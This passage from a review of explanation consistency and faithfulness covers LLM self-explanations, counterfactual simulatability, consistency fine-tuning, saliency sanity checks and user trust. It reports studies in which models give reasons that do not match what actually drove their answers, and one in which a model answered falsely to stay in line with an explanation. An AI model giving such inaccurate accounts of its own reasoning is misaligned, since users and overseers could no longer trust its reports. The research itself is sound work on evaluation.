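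*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found that the reasoning models write for opposite answers can be almost as similar as the reasoning they write for the same answer. Eight models answered factual questions after being given a document that contained a false answer. In 71 cases, a model accepted the false answer under one prompt and rejected it under another. The two pieces of reasoning had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.82 when the answers agreed and 0.14 for unrelated questions. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recited the same facts about a Japanese astronomer both times, but accepted the claim that he was a politician in one text and rejected it in the other.

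The comparison probably overstates the problem, because Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" before measuring similarity. Those phrases indicate whether the model relied on the document or on its own knowledge, which is arguably the reason for its choice. GPT-4o was an exception, since its reasoning changed reliably with its answer.

The opposite error occurs too. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025), researchers reworded programming tasks step by step. The models' written rationales drifted far from the originals, but of the rationales that had changed noticeably, more than half came with code that still passed the original tests.

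### New prompts and new versions

Some changes to a prompt also change the question. "Why did you refuse her?" and "What would she have to change?" can have different correct answers, just as two baselines can. Switching from a neutral to an assertive tone doesn't change the question, so it doesn't justify a different answer.

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked three models whether pairs of records, such as two camera listings, described the same thing. The prompts were a plain instruction, an instruction with ten worked examples, and a request for step-by-step reasoning, and each also asked the model to score how much each feature had contributed to its answer. Across ten datasets, these self-explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful. The prompts didn't specify how to calculate a score, and when asked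 how they had done it, the models described different and largely inconsistent procedures. Some of the instability may therefore come from the vagueness of "contribution", which occlusion and Shapley values also define differently.

Irrelevant wording can affect what a model reports about itself. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models an impossible task and a useless tool described as clearing their internal state. After using it, the models rated their own strain 1.17 points lower on a seven-point scale, although the task was still impossible. This evidence is indirect because the models reported a state, not a reason for an answer.

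Changing the model version can affect verdicts more than changing the prompt. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares how successive models judge the same research papers. Under one prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of them and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. Several changes to the prompt and software moved a given model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between the versions never fell below 43. The two versions therefore disagree on many papers, so one can't compare their reasons for the same verdict.

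A model's behaviour can also change while its version name stays the same, as *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found for one model between June and August. In June the model used extended reasoning in 59% of repeated queries, but in a configuration the researchers recovered later, it did so in all of them. Anyone who compares explanations collected months apart should therefore record the dates and check whether the answers have changed.

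### Testing what an explanation implies

The last two columns of the loan table suggest a better test than similarity of wording. One can work out from an explanation how the model should answer a related question, then ask the model that question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this property counterfactual simulatability. In their test, a language model writes related questions for each explanation, and a reader infers how the explained model would answer them. The researchers discard any question for which the explanation implies no answer. If C is the set of remaining questions, r(x′) the reader's inference and f(x′) the model's actual answer, then

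$$\mathrm{precision}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x'\in C}\mathbf 1\bigl[r(x')=f(x')\bigr]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If the bank's model accepts the applicant without debt and refuses the one with ten years of credit, the explanations from runs 1 and 3 have a precision of 1, and the explanation from run 2 has a precision of 0.

An explanation such as "she is a poor risk" implies almost nothing about other applicants. The researchers therefore also measure generality, which is one minus the average similarity between the questions in C, so an explanation that covers many different questions scores high.

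In one 2023 example, GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork, but it answered no when asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there. On yes-or-no questions of this kind, average precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 82% for GPT-4. Precision barely correlated with how plausible people found the explanations, so choosing the most convincing explanation would not have helped users predict the model's answers.

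A precision of 80% is hard to interpret, because a reader might guess most answers correctly without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this. They have other language models predict the explained model's answer to a related case, first without the explanation and then with it. Their measure is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

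$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

One study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases that differed in at most two features. Most of the cases were real records of people, such as patients or employees. GPT-5.2's explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions from 72.5% to 82.1%, which removed 35% of the errors. Across the models, the share of errors removed ranged from 11% to 37%.

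For each model, however, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

No explanation can make a model fully predictable if the model answers the same question differently in different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated that knowing Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would remove only 78% of the errors in predicting its answers. The model's explanations removed 36%, so most of the remaining errors had causes other than this variation.

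The result also depends on who reads the explanation and which related questions they get. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations helped both people and language models predict answers. The average gain was about 31 percentage points for a weaker language model but 15 for a stronger one, which could predict more answers without explanations. Adding background facts to the related questions reduced the stronger model's gain further, because it could often predict the answer from the facts alone.

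A more direct test is to ask a model to make a small edit to the input that would change its own answer, then check whether the answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues found a clear benefit of size only among smaller open models, so the trend may not extend to the strongest models.

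### Training models to be consistent

In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (2024), Chen, Singh and colleagues tried to train a model to give more consistent explanations. They started with questions and explanations, such as "Can sparrows fly?" and "All birds can fly". GPT-4 wrote related questions whose answers should follow from the explanation, such as whether penguins can fly. Claude 2 then answered them in line with the explanation, even when this made the answer false, as with penguins. Chen, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 13B, a small model by current standards, on the results. They measured consistency as precision, with a language model as the reader.

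| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency on related questions, four training datasets | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Consistency on related questions, seven other datasets | 76.1% | 79.4% |
| Consistency on rephrased questions, seven other datasets | 73.7% | 77.1% |
| Accuracy, four training datasets | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy, seven other datasets | 66.5% | 68.8% |

The relative gain on the training datasets is about 10%. Consistency on related questions rose on every dataset, but consistency on rephrased questions fell slightly on one. When LLaMA-2 generated its own training data for one dataset, consistency rose by 4.4% and accuracy fell by 5.4%.

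Training can raise consistency without improving any explanation. For one question about the release order of two films, the model's explanation stayed practically the same, but consistency rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because, after training, the model answered the related questions in line with that explanation.

Dix and colleagues propose a system that would store each explanation as a rule and openly use it to decide later cases that are close enough to the first. The explanation would then be true of those cases, since the rule decides them. But if the first explanation was wrong about the model, the system would extend the mistake to new people.

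### When the same reason keeps coming back

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that tests of this kind measure only self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, though researchers have often presented them as tests of faithfulness. One common test inserts words into the input. If the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the new words, the explanation fails. But a model could pass even if separate internal processes produced its answers and explanations, as long as the two happened to agree. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

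"Necessary" may be too strong for an explanation of a single case. Suppose a model refuses applicants with high debt unless they own a house. "Her debt is too high" is then a true reason for refusing an applicant who rents, but it would lead a reader to wrongly predict that the model also refuses homeowners with the same debt.

The tests also give conflicting results. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran them on the same models and data, the share of LLaMA 2 7B's explanations that passed on a single task ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. Scores also varied between runs because the models wrote different explanations each time. Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. Its scores varied much less between runs, but they describe it, like the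 other tests, as a measure of self-consistency.

Readers are unlikely to notice whether a model is self-consistent. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), three annotators rated the plausibility of explanations from models fine-tuned for greater self-consistency. The average rating was 2.88 out of 3, compared with 2.92 before the fine-tuning.

If the bank's model gives debt as the reason in all 20 runs, the bank can be fairly confident that the stated reason doesn't depend on the seed, but it still doesn't know whether debt caused the refusal. People often cite debt when they refuse loans, so a model trained on their writing might give that reason regardless of what produced its answer.

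Mayne and colleagues found partial support for this worry. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The replacements provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. For the GPT-5 family, for example, they removed 31.7% of prediction errors, compared with 35.9% for the models' own explanations. The difference suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack, but most of the benefit was available from a model in another family that had only the case and the answer.

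The reasoning a model writes before its answer can also be inconsistent with that answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B under pressure to abandon correct answers. In about half of the cases where the model abandoned one, its written reasoning was still correct when the answer first changed.

Testing whether a stated reason matters requires changing the input. Pawar and colleagues altered each client feature in turn and recorded how often the recommended adviser changed. In 58% of responses, at least one feature that the model had not named had more effect than the weakest of the three it had named. This figure may be somewhat inflated, because with 15 unnamed features and only three trials for each, one of them could show a larger effect by chance.

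The same study shows that explanations can agree with one another and still omit important features. GPT-5.4 named largely the same features at four levels of reasoning effort, with an average overlap of 0.83 out of 1. To measure each feature's strength, Pawar and colleagues hid the rest of the client's profile and tested how often that feature alone preserved the recommendation. By this measure, the model left out a stronger feature in 76% of responses without reasoning and in 40% at the highest level.

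Testing every feature this way takes many queries. Teofili and colleagues reduce the number by using the model's own explanations to decide which changes to try first. Their method matched the quality of explainers that search without this guidance, with as little as a tenth of the computation.

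## What consistency shows about faithfulness

A constant explainer, which gives every applicant the same scores, passes every consistency test. But its scores would stay the same even if the bank switched to a model that refused people based on their postcode. Consistency is therefore not sufficient for faithfulness. It is harder to say whether consistency is necessary, because a faithful explanation sometimes has to change.

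### When a difference proves an error

Let T be the quantity that an explanation should report, such as the exact Shapley values, and E the scores that the explainer returns. After a change of seed, setting, model or input, these become T′ and E′. The triangle inequality then gives

$$\max\bigl(\lVert E-T\rVert,\ \lVert E'-T'\rVert\bigr)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,\Bigl|\,\lVert E-E'\rVert-\lVert T-T'\rVert\,\Bigr|$$

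The left side is the larger of the two errors. If the explanation and the truth change by different amounts, at least one of the two explanations is wrong by at least half the difference between those amounts.

A new seed never changes T, so if an explanation is meant to give a single answer, any difference between two runs is error. The clerk's two lists of scores were 0.08 apart, so at least one of them was off by 0.04 or more. Explanations that allow for more than one answer can differ without error. The two masks that marked different dogs could both be right, and so could scores of 0.6 ± 0.1 and 0.5 ± 0.1.

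Changing the approximation settings doesn't change T, but changing the baseline does. In the example f = 2a + 3b, an explainer that returned the same scores for both baselines would be off by at least 6 for one of them. For patch size, nobody has specified which quantity the heatmap should report, so a difference between heatmaps made with two patch sizes doesn't prove either one wrong.

For functionally equivalent models, T is the same if it depends only on the function the models compute, as marginal Shapley values do. If the explanation is about the steps inside the network, T can differ between the models, and when it does, the explanations should differ too.

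How quickly T changes between similar inputs depends on the model. For max(x₁, x₂), the correct gradients for the two similar applicants were 1.41 apart, so if both received the same scores, the scores for at least one of them would be off by 0.71 or more.

### Explanations that ought to change

The inequality also covers explanations that change too little. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two tests on this idea. In one, they replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A heatmap that stays the same in either test can't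 show what the original network had learned. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore class the weight test as a measure of fidelity.

The gradient changed substantially in both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, hardly changed when the weights became random.

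Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In the heatmaps of a junco, a small bird, the outline remained visible after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized, and the rank correlation between absolute scores stayed high. But the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value or its distance from a baseline, so the image remains visible in the heatmap even when the gradient is noise.

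Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no model, produced images very similar to some heatmaps. Like the constant explainer, an edge detector ignores the model, but it is more realistic because it responds to the image. A network with random weights can behave much like an edge detector. In a network with a single random 3 × 3 filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active, and that pattern stays the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge.

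### Disputes over the randomisation test

Sarpong and Commey say that passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient for an explainer. Others have disputed that it is necessary, because the weight test assumes that T changes a lot when the weights do.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a heatmap might correctly mark it for both a trained and a random network. They designed tasks in which the correct heatmap had to differ between the two networks. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. The evidence consists largely of example heatmaps, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation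 doesn't always ignore the model.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. First, the test would rank random heatmaps above most real explainers, because two unrelated noise maps have zero covariance and therefore almost zero structural similarity. Gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do well on the test. Second, structural similarity can stay high for reasons unrelated to the explainer, so *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves it out when it runs the test.

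The other problem is that randomising from the top leaves part of T in place. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, it can't affect the output whatever the upper layers do, so a faithful explainer must keep its score at zero. Binder and colleagues also measured how well heatmaps predicted the effect of blurring parts of the image. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than all three under randomisation. These results don't settle which ranking is right, because the results of tests that hide pixels depend on what replaces them.

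Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each heatmap over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing. This narrowed the gap between the best and worst explainers only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in structural similarity on the network VGG-16. Another version avoids similarity altogether:

$$\mathrm{eMPRT}=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

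Here *e* is the original heatmap, ê is the heatmap after all the model's weights have been randomized, and ξ is the entropy of the histogram of scores, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over their range. Pure noise no longer gets the best score, because its entropy is about the same before and after randomization. But a histogram doesn't show where the scores are in the heatmap, so a heatmap whose pixels had all changed places would get zero, the same as one that hadn't changed. No explainer did best on every task.

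Results in 2026 still depend on how researchers measure similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the heatmaps built into an image classifier kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after randomisation, but the overlap of their top 10% of patches fell to 0.109, close to chance. Cosine similarity is misleading when all scores are positive, because even two unrelated heatmaps would have a cosine similarity of about 0.96 if their scores varied by a fifth of their mean.

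*GNN-VIEW* (2026) also compares random networks with one another as a baseline. For a model of the Earth's weather and climate systems, explanations from integrated gradients differed more between the trained and random networks than among the random ones. Integrated gradients therefore did fairly well, contrary to their earlier reputation. Some failures have a specific technical cause. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that the rank correlation for one version of LRP stayed near 1.00, and attributes this to exploding gradients.

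*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes random networks as a standard comparison for all interpretability methods. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show responses to photographs of people. Similarly, a simple classifier given the activations of a language model with random weights could partly predict whether film reviews were positive. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found the same problem with automated scores for sparse autoencoders. *The Dead Salmons* calls this comparison a low bar because several incompatible explanations may pass it.

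### An error that comparisons miss

An explainer can meet all four consistency demands wherever they are reasonable, pass the randomisation tests, and still be wrong. Suppose it computes the exact marginal Shapley values and then swaps the scores for debt and credit history. Reruns give the same scores, equivalent models get equal scores, and the scores of similar applicants differ by exactly as much as the correct scores would. When the model changes, the swapped scores also change by exactly as much as the correct ones. Swapping the same two entries in every list preserves all the distances and rank correlations between lists, so the right side of the inequality is always zero.

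No test that only compares explanations with one another can detect this mistake. Detecting it requires checking the scores against the model's behaviour, as the infidelity measure does, or against a model whose workings are known, such as the traffic-sign classifiers with planted triggers.

### Consistency as a sign of real patterns

So far, T has been a fact about the model. Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, considers people who want to learn about the world from an explanation.

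The argument starts by distinguishing users' purposes. Some users only want to know how a model turns inputs into outputs. Others want real patterns, regularities in the world that the model has picked up, such as a link between past and future repayment. Hancox-Li thinks more people need real patterns than it seems. A developer who wants to improve a model needs to know which relationships are likely to hold in new data, and an applicant who is refused a loan will probably take an explanation as a justification. A lender could reply that its legal duty is to give the factors behind its decision, which are facts about the model.

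The next premise, from the philosophy of science, is that a result is more likely to be real if several partly independent methods reach it. If three independent methods each err 20% of the time, all three err together in 0.8% of cases, whereas a single method with three steps that each fail 20% of the time goes wrong in 49%. But equally accurate models usually learn from the same records, so their errors are not independent. Hancox-Li leaves open how far such models count as independent. Some philosophers also object that agreement between theoretical models shows only what their assumptions imply. Hancox-Li answers that machine-learning models are built on data, but this doesn't help if the data are biased.

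The last premise is that explanations often lack this kind of robustness. Hancox-Li cites the instability of LIME and SHAP between similar inputs, and Dong and Rudin's analysis of a Rashomon set for predicting reoffending, in which models that relied less on criminal history relied more on race. The Rashomon set is the better evidence because it shows that the data didn't determine which feature mattered. When an explanation changes sharply between similar inputs, it may be reflecting a real threshold. In many countries, for example, someone one day short of 18 can't take out a loan.

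Hancox-Li concludes that explanations should be robust to the extent that we want them to reveal real patterns. One objection is that most machine-learning models only predict and don't represent causes. Hancox-Li replies that researchers can still learn from a model that two features interact, and then investigate why. The conclusion is convincing when the goal is to find real patterns, but it doesn't apply to an auditor of one particular model, since that model may not use the most robust pattern in the data.

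### Agreement between different explainers

The same reasoning about independent methods applies to explainers. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) propose two criteria. Explanatory robustness requires different methods with the same goal to give matching explanations of the same case and different explanations of different cases. Explanation method robustness, which they want established first, requires each method to treat similar cases alike and distinct cases differently. The constant explainer fails because it never distinguishes between cases.

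Applied strictly, the criteria would also reject some correct explanations, such as the two gradients in the max(x₁, x₂) example. They would rule out giving two very different applicants the same reason, such as debt, though Schuster and Boge allow for this by requiring distinct explanations only with high probability. Schuster and Boge also argue that consistency is generally the only available way to make explanations more trustworthy, since nobody knows the correct ones. This goes too far, because researchers can build tasks where the correct explanation is known, as Yona and Greenfeld did.

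Agreement between explainers is weaker evidence that they are right when they share errors. Suppose two explainers each name the right main feature, out of five, for 70% of applicants. If their errors are independent and evenly spread over the other features, they agree on the right feature for 49% of applicants and on a wrong one for 2%, so an agreed answer is right 96% of the time. Now suppose both name the same wrong feature for 20% of applicants and err independently on the rest, with each still 70% accurate overall. An agreed answer is then right 75% of the time, only slightly more often than the 70% for one explainer alone.

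Common explainers share errors. Adebayo and colleagues note that integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and one version of LRP all approximate gradient times input on ReLU networks. Three matching heatmaps from these methods may therefore be little better evidence than one. LIME and SHAP both query the model on artificial inputs, which is why the attack by Slack and colleagues worked on both.

Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Krishna and colleagues' low correlations between methods could arise because most of the methods were wrong or because they measured different things. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applied the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT to neural networks that plan vehicle routes. Perturbing each method's top-ranked location changed the network's decision about equally often, within 2 percentage points on average. The three methods were about equally faithful by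 that test, yet they disagreed about which group of features mattered.

### Agreement as a target

Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein (2025), in *Tuning for Trustworthiness*, made agreement between explainers a goal when choosing a network's design and training settings. The network predicted Californian house prices from eight features. To measure agreement, they averaged each explainer's scores over many houses, ranked the features by those averages, and took the mean Spearman correlation between the rankings from integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP. One search minimised prediction error alone, another gave error and agreement equal weight, and a third combined them after setting an acceptable range for each.

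| | Error only | Equal weights | Acceptable ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, validation data | 0.524 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Agreement, test data | 0.826 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Mean squared error, validation data | 0.269 | 0.286 | 0.267 |
| Mean squared error, test data | 0.266 | 0.359 | 0.346 |

Agreement became almost perfect. With eight features, a value of 0.984 means that two explainers gave identical rankings and the third swapped one neighbouring pair. Accuracy fell little or not at all on the validation data, which guided the search, but on the test data the error was 35% and 30% higher. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein suggest that models with high agreement may cope better with unfamiliar data, but they haven't tested this. Their comparison covers one small dataset, so the loss of accuracy could be quite different on others.

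High agreement may reflect the model's simplicity more than the quality of the explanations. In a linear model, all three explainers score each feature as its weight times its distance from the baseline, so they agree perfectly even if the model predicts badly. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein plotted 94 untuned networks. Every network with an error above 0.5 had an agreement of at least 0.75, while the most accurate one had about 0.35. They acknowledge that agreement doesn't measure whether explanations are correct.

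If the bank uses the tuned network to make its decisions, the explanations at least concern the right model. Tuning the explainer for consistency is riskier, because the constant explainer would get the best possible score. A very strong prior in BayLIME brings it closer to the constant explainer, and smoothing can make different classifiers look alike. Anyone who optimises an explainer for consistency therefore also needs to set a minimum for faithfulness, as OptiLIME does by requiring a certain fit.

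### How users respond

Users may not notice that an explanation is unfaithful. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people guessed ages from photographs of faces with a model's help. Faulty heatmaps did not significantly reduce trust in the model's predictions. People rated random explanations 4.71 out of 7, against 5.37 for good ones, and most found the explanations reasonable even when the heatmaps obviously didn't focus on the face. Random heatmaps could still have reduced trust moderately, since the confidence interval for their effect included guesses up to 1.5 years further from the model's.

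Visible contradictions seem to affect how much people rely on a model's answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong, but they relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained contradictory statements. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had contradictions, which had arisen naturally, so other features of those three texts may explain part of the effect. If the effect is real, training a model to write more consistent explanations could remove a useful warning sign from its wrong answers.

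An explanation can also include reasons to doubt the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), the share of wrong answers among those users judged correct was lowest when the explanation gave points for and against the answer. Showing several explanations of a model may be less successful. Hancox-Li reports that Lakkaraju and Bastani built a tool for exploring different explanations and found that users largely distrusted it. In the same research, people found explanations of a bail-decision model much more acceptable when the explanations left out race and gender, although all the explanations matched the model's predictions about equally well.

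None of these experiments tested the clerk's situation, in which two runs give different reasons for the same decision. The refused applicant sees only one letter, so she cannot tell that the reasons differ.
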